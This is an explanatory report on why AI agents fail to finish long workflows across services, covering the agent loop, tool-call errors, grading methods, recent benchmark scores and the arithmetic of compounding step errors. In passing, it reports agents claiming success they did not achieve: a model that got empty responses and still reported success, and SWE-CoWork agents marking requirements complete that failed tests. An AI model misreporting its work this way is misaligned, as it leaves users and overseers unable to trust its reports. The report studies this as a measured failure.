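# Why AI agents fail to complete long workflows across several software services

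## How does an agent operate several services, and what is an execution error?

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Many agents act on services, which are separate pieces of software with their own data and rules, such as an email account, a customer database or a payment system. Someone gives the agent an instruction in plain language, and the agent does the searching, form-filling and replying that a person would otherwise do. This work is often a workflow, a task with many steps that depend on one another and usually involve more than one service. Agents often fail to finish workflows, even when no single step looks hard.

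A small hotel might let an agent handle its inbox. A guest, Dana Reyes, has paid $420 for two nights from 12 June and emails to ask if she can come on 19 June instead. The later nights cost $360, and the hotel charges $15 for any change. The agent has to read the email, find Dana's record, change the booking, refund the remaining $45, update the staff calendar and reply to her.

### The agent loop

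A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or send money by itself. That falls to the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, passes results back and manages its memory. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a hotel agent would work in much the same way:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request.
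2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names an operation and its arguments.
3. If the model has produced a tool call, the harness carries it out and collects the response.
4. The harness adds the call and the response to the end of the prompt and gives the model this longer text.
5. The model chooses again. The loop stops when the model writes a message without requesting another tool.

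Suppose the agent has read Dana's email and now wants her customer record. The call, slightly simplified, could look like this:

```json
{ "name": "find_customer",
  "arguments": { "email": "dana.reyes@example.com" } }
```

And the customer database could respond:

```json
{ "content": [ { "type": "text",
    "text": "1 match: Dana Reyes, customer_id C-2291" } ],
  "isError": false }
```

This format comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP specifies how to describe tools to a model and how to pass calls and results between the harness and a service. In July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

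When the agent next asks the booking system for Dana's reservations, the model has to write C-2291 into the new call, because nothing else carries the number over. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a shop's server that creates a basket and returns an identifier, which the model must repeat in each later call about the basket. The maintainers at Model Context Protocol prefer this to hiding the information in the connection, because the model can see the identifier and pass it between tools. The drawback is that the workflow relies on the model to write the right identifier each time, and a model can copy a number wrongly or pick the wrong one.

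The prompt also keeps growing. Every model has a context window, a limit on the amount of text it can handle at once, and an agent that makes hundreds of calls can fill it. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. The test harness in *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) summarises tool results after every round because some tools return very long outputs. Either method could drop a payment number that the agent needs ten steps later.

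The basic loop also does not check that the work is complete. The agent stops when the model writes its closing message, and that message can be false. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked, but has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

### Tool calls, code and screens

The `find_customer` call goes through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. Ready-made tool calls are the tidiest way for an agent to act because each tool comes with a list of the arguments it takes, so the harness or the service can reject a call that does not match.

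An agent can instead write code that sends requests to the API directly. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) tested agents that wrote short command-line scripts to operate copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. They argue that code works better than tool calls when there are hundreds or thousands of tools, but that it requires more planning and record-keeping from the agent. A script can make some of that record-keeping easier by copying an identifier from one response into the next request, so the model doesn't have to retype it.

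When software has no usable API, an agent can operate it through the screen as a person does, by looking at screenshots, clicking, typing and scrolling. Anthropic notes that this lets an agent use any program with a graphical interface, including old business software. It also creates more chances for error, because the agent must find the right button as well as the right booking.

### The booking change in twenty steps

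The table below lists all the steps in Dana's request. The last column shows what each step needs from earlier ones, with the number of the step that supplied it.

| Step | Service | Action | Needs from earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email | Find the unanswered request | – |
| 2 | Email | Open it and note the sender and dates | Message ID (1) |
| 3 | Customers | Search for the guest | Email address (2) |
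| 4 | Customers | Open the record and check the name | Customer ID (3) |
| 5 | Bookings | List the guest's bookings | Customer ID (3) |
| 6 | Bookings | Open the right one | Booking ID (5), old dates (2) |
| 7 | Bookings | Read the change rules | Rate code (6) |
| 8 | Bookings | Check that a room is free | Room type (6), new dates (2) |
| 9 | Bookings | Get the new price | Room type (6), new dates (2) |
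| 10 | None | Work out the refund | Old price (6), fee (7), new price (9) |
| 11 | Bookings | Change the dates | Booking ID (5), new dates (2) |
| 12 | Bookings | Reopen the booking to confirm | Booking ID (5) |
| 13 | Payments | Find the original payment | Payment reference (6) |
| 14 | Payments | Check for an earlier refund | Payment ID (13) |
| 15 | Payments | Issue the refund | Payment ID (13), amount (10) |
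| 16 | Payments | Confirm that it went through | Refund ID (15) |
| 17 | Calendar | Find the entry for the stay | Booking ID (5) |
| 18 | Calendar | Move the entry | Event ID (17), new dates (2) |
| 19 | Customers | Add a note to the record | Customer ID (3), refund ID (15) |
| 20 | Email | Reply to the guest | Message ID (1), new dates (2), amount (10) |

Every step after the first depends on earlier steps. If the agent opens the wrong booking at step 6, the room type, price, refund and payment reference will all be wrong too, and every later call may still run without returning an error.

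Researchers deliberately build this kind of dependence into their tests. In 147 of the 224 tasks that Pysklo and colleagues wrote, the prompt leaves out identifiers, and the agent has to find them by querying the service. Those tasks are shorter than Dana's. Each uses a single service, and the shortest solution takes 5.3 requests on average and 24 at most. Wang and colleagues' tasks use up to three tool servers and can run much longer. On these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, made about 79 calls per task, many of them in parallel.

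### Where the fault lies

The hotel can end up with an unhappy guest for different reasons. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) helps separate them by distinguishing between planning, knowledge and execution. Planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order. Knowledge is information about the types of step and how to combine them. Execution is carrying out the planned steps.

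If the agent refunds Dana before checking that a room is free on 19 June, or leaves the staff calendar out of its plan, it has made a planning error. If it refunds $60 because it has no way of learning about the $15 fee, the error comes from missing knowledge. Pysklo and colleagues saw this second kind of error when they asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to organise files into a "hub", a feature that Box had opened to other programs only in July 2025. Without documentation, the model tried an older feature, got empty responses and still reported success. It used the right requests and completed the task when the documentation was included in its prompt.

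An execution error is a mistake in carrying out a step, as opposed to choosing the wrong step or lacking the information needed for it. For example, an agent may have the fee information and a sound plan but type $54 instead of $45, or mistakenly send the ID of a stay Dana has booked for October.

Sometimes a failure starts with the service. Suppose the payment system issues the refund, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent has made no mistake yet. If it sends the refund again without checking whether the first one went through, Dana receives $90. The second payment is a side effect, meaning a change to a service that the task did not call for. Both the service's fault and the agent's missing check contributed to this failure, so labeling it with only one would leave out the other.

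These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Documentation will not cure a copying mistake, and a better plan will not keep a payment system online. Sinha and colleagues also argue that critics have mistaken execution failures for an inability to reason: a model that follows the correct plan for many steps and then slips evidently had the plan. (Experiments that supply the plan and the knowledge, and leave only the execution to the model, test this directly.)

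Other researchers use "execution" much more narrowly. Pysklo and colleagues limit execution errors to malformed output, syntax errors and crashes in the agent's code, and they class a wrong identifier as a "parameter error". *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reserves "execution failure" for errors at run time and puts incorrect tool calls in a separate category. Wang and colleagues count a call as an execution success if it runs without a runtime error and returns a valid result, so the $54 refund would count as a success.

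Wang and colleagues conclude that execution is no longer the main bottleneck, and 99.1% of GPT-5's calls in their tests ran successfully. Sinha and colleagues, however, call execution an understudied weakness. Both can be right, because a call can run successfully and still contain the wrong number. From here on, "execution error" has the broad meaning, which includes wrong values that a service accepts.

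The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification divides error messages in yet another way. "Protocol errors" cover unknown tools, malformed requests and server errors, which a model is less likely to be able to fix. "Tool execution errors" cover failing APIs, invalid inputs and broken business rules, and the harness should show these to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. A date in the wrong format and an outage at the payment company are therefore both reported as tool execution errors, though only the date is the agent's mistake. The $54 refund produces neither kind of error message unless the payment system has a rule against it.

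Categorizing failures is also hard. Bi and colleagues gave language models the records of failed attempts and asked them to identify the cause. The best model, GPT-5.1, reached 18.15% accuracy. Many published counts of error types come from failures that a model classified, so small differences between categories deserve little weight.

### Grading an attempt

The most direct way to measure how often agents finish a task is to grade the final state, meaning the data that the services hold when the agent stops. Pysklo and colleagues copy every table in the service's database before and after the attempt, then check the differences against a list of assertions describing the changes that should appear. For Dana, these might be a booking with the new dates, one refund of $45, a moved calendar entry, a note on her record and a sent reply. The graders ignore a few fields, such as automatic timestamps.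 Any other unlisted change, such as deleting an unrelated record, counts as a side effect and brings the task's score to zero, even if the agent satisfied eight of ten assertions.

Grading by final state lets the agent choose its own route and makes it hard to pass by merely claiming success in a closing message. But the grade is only as reliable as the list of assertions used to check that state. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

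Graders also learn little from a final-state check about whether the reply to Dana was polite or clear. To judge that, they give a person or another model a rubric, which is a list of qualities to score. Wang and colleagues have a model rate six qualities from 1 to 10, including how fully the agent completed the task and how accurate its arguments were. They repeat the rating five times, reordering the rubric each time, because the order alone can change a judge's scores. Rubrics suit open-ended work, but Anthropic advises checking model judges against human experts.

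If the agent does everything for Dana except issue the refund, it satisfies four of the five assertions, which earns 80% under partial credit but fails under strict grading. The choice of grading method can change how models compare. In the tests by Pysklo and colleagues, without documentation, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Flash earned almost the same partial-credit score, 74.9 and 73.8 out of 100, but Grok passed 52% of the tasks outright and Gemini passed 67%. The strict score is more informative for someone who wants to hand over a whole workflow, because a single missed step, such as the refund, can leave the guest's problem unsolved.

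The completion rate is the share of single attempts that meet every requirement of the task. Researchers also write it pass@1. Two related measures cover repeated attempts: pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k  and  pass^k = *p*^k.

How reliable an agent looks depends on whether it must succeed on every attempt or at least once. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and makes three attempts. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

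These formulas apply only to a single task. Suppose an agent completes half the tasks in a test every time and each of the others on 50% of attempts. Its average completion rate is again 75%, but its pass^3 is the average of 100% and 12.5%, about 56%. Cubing the average gives the wrong answer, so researchers have to repeat each task to learn how consistent an agent is.

For a hotel, pass^k is usually the better guide, because guests expect every request to go right. A high pass@k helps when someone can review several attempts and keep the best, as a programmer can with code. Each attempt in a test starts from a fresh copy of the data, but at the hotel, a second attempt at Dana's request starts from whatever the first one left behind, perhaps a booking with new dates and a refund of the wrong amount.

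## How often do current agents finish long workflows?

In two tests from late 2026, one of everyday errands and one of office work, the best agents finished their tasks between 60% and 70% of the time. Top scores on other recent tests range from under 8% to about 75%. The tests differ in length, kind of work and how they grade incomplete work, so a score means little without a description of the test.

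### Everyday tasks in messy folders

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, with 84,600 attempts in total. The researchers took more than 10 million requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share, grouped similar ones together, and asked developers to build realistic tasks from the most common groups. Each task has a short request, typically about 43 words, and a workspace of files like those on a busy person's laptop. The median workspace holds 188 files, including emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets, chat logs and receipts. Some are out of date, some contradict each other, and a few are phishing emails.

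In one task, the user wants a dinner spot for Zainab, who is meeting three friends after work. A saved web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open, but an email from that afternoon says it has closed for a private event. Baan Thai has a free table, but at a branch farther away than the one the user might assume. One of the friends can't eat shellfish, another can't eat sesame, and Zainab has to be back online by 8:45. Only Kesar Kitchen meets all the conditions, and the evidence for that is scattered through 180 files.

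Code checks the answers in ten of the tasks. For the other 90, a judge model, GPT-6.1 Sol, grades each attempt against a rubric of five to 13 yes-or-no criteria. These cover correctness, such as picking the right restaurant, and safety, such as leaving a friend's private messages out of the recommendation. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, which Koc and colleagues call all-or-nothing grading, so their pass rate excludes partly completed tasks.

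Each model ran in five harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi, except that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was not tested in Hermes. Each pairing of model and harness had three attempts at each task at each of three effort settings, which control how much reasoning a model does. The table gives the results for eight of the models, in percent.

| Model | Average completion rate | Worst and best harness | At highest effort | All three attempts pass |
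|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 55.4 to 65.3 | 64.3 | 48.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9 | 60.0 to 65.3 | 63.5 | 47.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4 | 53.2 to 64.7 | 63.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8 | 56.6 to 60.6 | 66.4 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7 | 54.1 to 63.7 | 56.3 | 44.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0 | 45.1 to 49.3 | 52.9 | 29.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4 | 30.2 to 39.2 | 43.1 | 19.4 |
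| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8 | 15.1 to 21.3 | 21.0 | 8.5 |

The top three models are too close to rank with confidence. Thirteen of the 19 models finished fewer than half of their attempts, and the average completion rate across all 84,600 attempts was 42.9%.

The averages don't show the effect of the effort setting. Eighteen of the 19 models did better at their highest setting than at their lowest. GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 50.5% to 66.4%, which ranks it first when models are compared at their highest settings. The best combination of model, harness and setting, known only in hindsight, was GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort in Pi, which scored 70.0% and so still failed three attempts in ten.

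Changing the harness usually matters much less than changing the model. The best and worst models in the same harness were typically 47.9 percentage points apart, compared with 8.3 points for the same model in its best and worst harnesses. Among the five leading models, however, the harness made slightly more difference than the model (9.6 points against 7.9). GPT-6.1 Sol finished 64.7% of its attempts in Hermes and 53.2% in Claude Code. Koc and colleagues warn against generalising from those five models because they chose them by their scores. A new harness also changes the instructions, tools and runtime together, so nobody can tell from these numbers which change helped.

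The OpenClaw Foundation helped run the study, but its own harness, OpenClaw, ranked in the middle of the five. It is more concerning that the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, is also one of the leading models tested, since a model may prefer answers written the way it would write them. Koc and colleagues compared the judge with human graders, but they sampled by type of criterion and by verdict, not by model, so the comparison wasn't designed to detect whether the judge favoured its own answers.

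ShellBench also covers only part of what an agent does in a workflow like Dana's booking change. The tasks use local files and simulated applications, and they are not all long. For 86 of the 90 judge-graded tasks, the judge checks what the agent left in the workspace, and for the other four it checks an answer saved inside an application. The dinner task ends in a short note, so the agent doesn't have to move a booking or avoid sending a refund twice. The task mostly tests whether an agent can find the right facts among misleading ones and satisfy every condition.

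GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.5% depends on the choice of tasks, so it doesn't mean the model would complete 62.5% of the errands people actually give it. While building the test, Koc and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on draft tasks and considered difficulty when deciding which to accept. Easier tasks would have raised every model's score, so the comparisons between models are more informative than the scores themselves.

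### Three attempts at the same task

ShellBench ran each model on each task three times under the same conditions, so its results can separate tasks an agent can't do from tasks it does unreliably. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in 75.1% of the sets of three attempts, and all three times in 48.8%.

If every attempt at every task had the same 62.5% chance of success, the formulas for pass@3 and pass^3 would give very different figures:

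pass@3 = 1 − 0.375³ ≈ 95%  and  pass^3 = 0.625³ ≈ 24%.

The real results are much less mixed. GPT-6 Astra always succeeded in about 49% of the sets and always failed in about 25%, while the outcome varied between attempts in the remaining 26%. Most of its failures are on particular tasks, which it fails again when it starts over. Rerunning the agent would therefore rescue fewer tasks than the 62.5% suggests. An agent that has handled one kind of request correctly several times is also more likely to handle that kind correctly again than its average score implies.

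Some of the variation may come from the grading rather than the agent. Koc (2026) notes in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that the judge graded each attempt only once, so a borderline answer could pass one time and fail another. If so, the agents are a little more consistent than their results suggest.

Weaker models were less successful and less consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 47.0% of single attempts but passed all three attempts in only 29.4% of sets of three. GPT-6 Luna passed 18.8% of single attempts and all three in 8.5% of sets.

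### Work across many applications

The Toolathlon test is closer to the hotel's problem, because its agents have to change data in several services. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes its 108 tasks, which draw on 32 applications, including Google Calendar, the notes and database program Notion, and the online shop software WooCommerce. The applications offer 604 tools in total. Each task gives the agent only a few applications but loads every tool in those applications, so the agent has to ignore many that it doesn't need.

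In one task, the agent must grade a programming assignment. It searches an inbox for the students' submissions, downloads each program and runs it. It then enters a score in Canvas, a system for managing courses, giving 10 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. Some students have submitted more than once, and only the latest version counts. The task instructions also leave out details, as people do. A user might ask the agent to add job applicants to a Notion database without mentioning how to format the entries or where to find out which jobs are still open. The agent can work out both by looking at what is already there.

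Li and colleagues scored each task with its own script, which checks the final state without using a judge model. The best model in their 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks. The best model with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, completed 20.1%. These results show how hard the tasks were for models a year ago, but they aren't directly comparable with the 2026 scores, which are for a newer generation of agents.

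Toolathlon's tasks take about 20 turns on average, where a turn is one pass through the agent loop. Some newer tests have far longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per workflow in *OSWorld2.0*.

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests agents on 56 simulated workdays, each set in a different imaginary company. In each, the agent works for nine simulated hours with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. It has to keep up with routine duties while advancing a project that involves several departments. Only the colleagues can do some parts of the project, so the agent has to ask them in time and follow up. New events during the day can change what is most urgent.

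Software checks whether the right things happened in the business systems on time and whether the agent did anything the rules prohibit. A day counts as solved only if the agent met every responsibility and took no prohibited action.

Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. With only 56 days, chance could shift a score by about 12 points either way, so the exact gap between the top two models is uncertain, but their lead over most of the other models is too large to be explained by chance.

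The highest score on ORGWorld's day-long test is above the highest average on ShellBench, where some tasks end in a single note, so length is evidently not the only thing that makes a task hard. Scores do seem to be more spread out on the longer test. On ShellBench, only two of 19 models finished fewer than 20% of their attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon were about three points apart there, but 14 points apart on ORGWorld. The two tests didn't use the same list of models, so this comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that a modest difference between models grows when the work has many dependent parts.

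According to *CoworkerBench* (2026), which describes a similar test of office agents, ORGWorld's simulated colleagues follow behavioural scripts that the test's designers wrote. Real colleagues are less predictable. They go on leave, misread messages and sometimes give wrong answers confidently. They also sometimes notice an agent's mistake and correct it without being asked, so it isn't clear whether agents would find a real office harder or easier.

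Results on other tests of professional work vary widely. Mercor, which builds tests with professionals in each field, runs one called APEX-Agents. Its tasks come from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, take several hours, and require moving between Google's office applications. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5%, give or take 4.7 points. The same model scored just 37.9% on ShellBench, or 48.9% at its highest effort setting.

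Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, publishes lower scores for other kinds of long professional work. On Agents' Last Exam V1.1, which covers valuable workflows whose outcomes can be checked, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 46.9%. On a test in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets, the best pass rate is 15.8%. We therefore can't predict much about how an agent will do on one set of long professional tasks from a 75% score on another.

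### Partial and full completion

Many failed attempts complete most of the work. *SWE-CoWork*, a test for coding agents, is a particularly clear example (Xuan, 2026). It consists of 101 programming assignments, each of which puts the agent in a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a brief handover note. It has to gather the detailed requirements from its colleagues and the workplace records, resolve contradictions among them, and then write the code.

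The graders use tests that the agent can't see. The main ones are "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail on the original code and should pass once the agent makes the right change. The two best of the eleven models passed about 63% of these tests but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments, or at most eight of 101.

To test whether agents fail because they never find out everything they are supposed to build, the experimenters gave two models, Seed Evolving and GPT-6 Astra, the complete requirements at the start. The share of tests they satisfied rose by about 16 percentage points, but the share of assignments they completed didn't change. Missing information therefore accounts for some of the unfinished work. So few assignments were completed in either condition that a small improvement would be hard to see, so the experiment doesn't rule out that better information sometimes helps an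 agent finish.

Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about a piece of work to the colleague responsible for that work, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, agents often failed to ask again. Even when they had the requirements, agents left parts of the code unfinished.

This pattern also appears outside programming. *ClawMark* tests office agents on tasks that run over several simulated days. The best weighted score, which gives credit for partial progress, was 75.8 out of 100, but the best strict success rate was 20.0%.

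Google's test for Android programming reports both the share of tasks each model passes and its average progress toward a full solution. In the November entry of Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 40.0% of 30 tasks and got 80.9% of the way to a full solution on average. Google calls the second figure the "completion rate", a term this report uses for the share of jobs finished, so the two are easy to confuse. In the September entry, GPT-6 Astra got slightly further on average, at 82.2%, but passed only 28.0% of tasks. With 30 tasks, the difference in pass rates could be luck, but a buyer who compared only the partial scores would not see it.

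The payments company Stripe found something similar when it had agents write code that connects a business to its payment system. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports an average score of 78.1%, with 29.4% of attempts passing every required check.

| Test | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-CoWork, two leading models | about 63% of tests | under 8% |
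| ClawMark, best scores | 75.8 out of 100 | 20.0% |
| Android test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% | 40.0% |
| Android test, GPT-6 Astra | 82.2% | 28.0% |
| Stripe's test, all attempts | 78.1% | 29.4% |

### Is all-or-nothing grading too strict?

Given these gaps, one could object that the agents mostly do well and the grading creates the failures. Even good work will fail if it must meet every requirement on a long enough list.

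ShellBench's dinner task is the best evidence for the objection. Of 846 attempts, 828 picked the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only one of the nine criteria, which required the note to name all the sources behind the recommendation. Without that criterion, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%. Most people looking for a restaurant would be happy with any of those 518 notes. The same problem could affect many other tasks, because 77 of the 100 tasks have at least one criterion about naming sources.

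The user asked for the note to include "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call", so an agent that leaves them out has not done what it was told. The folder is full of outdated listings, and naming the files lets the user check that the agent relied on the current email and not on the old web page. The judge accepts shortened file names, so the agents didn't fail over formatting.

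This reply seems right, but it doesn't fully justify the grade. The rubric requires five particular sources: the group chat, Zainab's calendar, a record of what past dinners cost, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. The user asked for the files that were "decisive" and never said there were five. In one attempt that Koc and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 5.5 left out two of them. Sensible people could disagree about whether the list of vouchers was decisive, and someone who received a note with three of the five files might well feel that the agent had answered the request.

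In other tasks, the strict criteria protect the user from worse errors than a missing file name. In a task about freight bills, the agent must not recommend paying twice, paying a wrong total or releasing money for the wrong month, and 340 of 846 attempts failed this criterion. In another task, the plan for the day must ensure that someone collects a child from school, and 646 of 846 attempts failed this criterion. An agent could fail it just by not mentioning the pickup. These criteria aren't typical, as they are among the most frequently failed safety criteria in the tasks that Koc and colleagues are releasing. But under partial credit, recommending a duplicate payment would lose the agent only one mark among several.

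Across all of ShellBench, 11.2% of the attempts that met every correctness criterion failed on safety. Grading on correctness alone would have counted those 4,560 attempts as successes.

A better complaint about ShellBench is that strict grading magnifies the judge's mistakes, because one wrongly failed criterion is enough to fail an otherwise perfect attempt. Koc and colleagues asked people to grade a sample of individual criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with them on 89.9% of the 278 decisions that had a clear human answer. But people agreed with only 64 of the judge's 80 fails, including 10 of the 17 on safety criteria. They also disagreed with 12 of its 198 passes, though a wrong pass rescues an attempt only if nothing else is wrong with it.

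This can't be converted into a corrected score. Koc and colleagues deliberately included many failed criteria in their sample, so its error rates don't apply to the whole test, and they didn't have people regrade complete attempts. The true completion rates may well be somewhat higher than the published ones.

Agents also fail often when software grades their work, so the judge can't be the main reason they fail. ORGWorld uses software checks, and most models tested on it still solved fewer than one day in five. SWE-CoWork runs the agents' code against executable tests, and its completion rates are even lower.

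An attempt that fails under strict grading can still leave useful work, which a person could finish more easily if agents reliably reported what they had left undone. In SWE-CoWork, however, 31% of the requirements that agents reported as complete failed their tests, so a person finishing the job would first have to recheck the work reported as complete.

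## Why does a small error rate ruin a long task?

When a task needs every step to be right, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances at each step, which shrinks quickly as steps are added. Dana's booking change has 20 steps. An agent that gets each one right 99% of the time completes it only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). If the hotel receives 40 such requests a month, staff will have to fix about seven of them.

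### Success over many steps

Let *p* be the step accuracy, meaning the chance that the agent gets one step right, and let n be the number of steps. Assume that *p* is the same at every step, that errors are independent (one error makes another neither more nor less likely), and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Then

chance of success = *p*^n.

| Step accuracy | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
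|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 36% | 13% | 34 |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 90% | 78% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 693 |

The last column comes from turning the formula around. Choose a success rate s, set *p*^n equal to it, and take logarithms of both sides:

n × ln(*p*) = ln(s), so H = ln(s) / ln(*p*).

Sinha and colleagues call H the horizon length. It is the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of having made no errors falls to a chosen success rate. For a success rate of 50% and an accuracy of 99% per step, H is ln(0.5) / ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. Raising accuracy to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, cuts the error rate to a tenth and increases H to about 693 steps.

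Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that tests of single steps can make progress look slower than it is. Suppose the longest task an agent can complete half the time keeps doubling, from one step to two, four, eight, 16, 32 and 64. The accuracy it needs on each step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. The last doubling adds 32 steps but only about one percentage point of accuracy, so anyone tracking accuracy alone would think progress had almost stopped.

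To complete 99% of 20-step booking changes, the agent can make only about one error in every 2,000 steps.

### Catching and fixing errors

Agents repair some of their mistakes. A failed call usually returns an error message, and the agent can correct the call and send it again. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, 99.1% of GPT-5's calls ran successfully. At that rate, a typical task of 79 calls has only a 49% chance of having no failed calls, so if every failed call ended the task, GPT-5 would have failed about half of such tasks from failed calls alone.

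To include repair in the formula, let *r* be the share of errors that the agent catches and fixes before they do any damage. The chance that a step leaves an error behind is then (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*). If the agent gets 98% of steps right and fixes 75% of its errors, this chance is 2% × 25%, or 0.5%. Its effective step accuracy is therefore 99.5%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 13% to 61%.

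This assumes that looking for errors does no harm. An agent that reviews its work may "correct" something that was right. If the agent in this example spoils one correct step in 200, its success rate over 100 steps drops from 61% to 37%, which removes half of the benefit of reviewing.

Some errors also can't be undone, or give the agent no sign that anything went wrong. The payment system accepts a $54 refund as readily as a $45 one. Suppose the agent fixes 75% of its errors at the other 19 steps of Dana's request but none at the refund step. It completes 89% of requests, compared with 90% if it also fixed 75% of its refund errors. But the refund step causes about a sixth of all failures instead of a twentieth, so a larger share of failures cost money.

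### Unequal steps and unequal tasks

Real steps aren't equally hard. If an agent always completes 19 steps of a workflow but completes the other one only 80% of the time, its average accuracy is 99%. It finishes the workflow 80% of the time, about as often as an agent with 99% accuracy on every step. But removing ten of the easy steps wouldn't help the first agent finish more often, because all its failures come from the hard one. Accuracy can also change during a task, and Sinha and colleagues found that it often fell in their experiments.

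The assumption that errors are independent matters even more. Suppose half of the hotel's requests come through its own website, and the agent never makes a mistake with them. The other half come through a travel agency whose records confuse the agent, so it gets only 98% of those steps right. Average step accuracy is again 99%, but the agent finishes 57% of 100-step requests, not the 37% that the formula gives for 99%. At 200 steps, it finishes 51% instead of 13%. The difference arises because all the errors fall in the travel agency requests, so the website requests succeed at any length.

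GPT-6 Astra showed something of this pattern on ShellBench, where it usually passed a task on all three attempts or on none. Raising its average step accuracy to the power of the number of steps would underestimate its success rate on long tasks overall and overestimate it on the ones that are hard for it.

The formula also treats every step as essential. If the agent forgets the note on Dana's record, a strict grader fails the attempt even though Dana has her room and her refund.

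### Time horizons

Counting steps is a poor way to compare agents, because one agent may write a single script where another makes ten calls. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks it relies on experts' estimates or on times from quality checks. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

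chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR gets the 80% horizon from the same curve.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, software can score them automatically, and the human times are for people new to the project. METR's long tasks are closer to debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share the work.

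Horizons have grown quickly. The LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours at 50% (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, was published on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no success rate for the one-week figure, but METR's headline numbers are normally for 50%.

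The most recent 80% figure is older and less certain. *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End*, an AI-written article from gentic.news, puts Claude Mythos at three to four hours in late May 2026.

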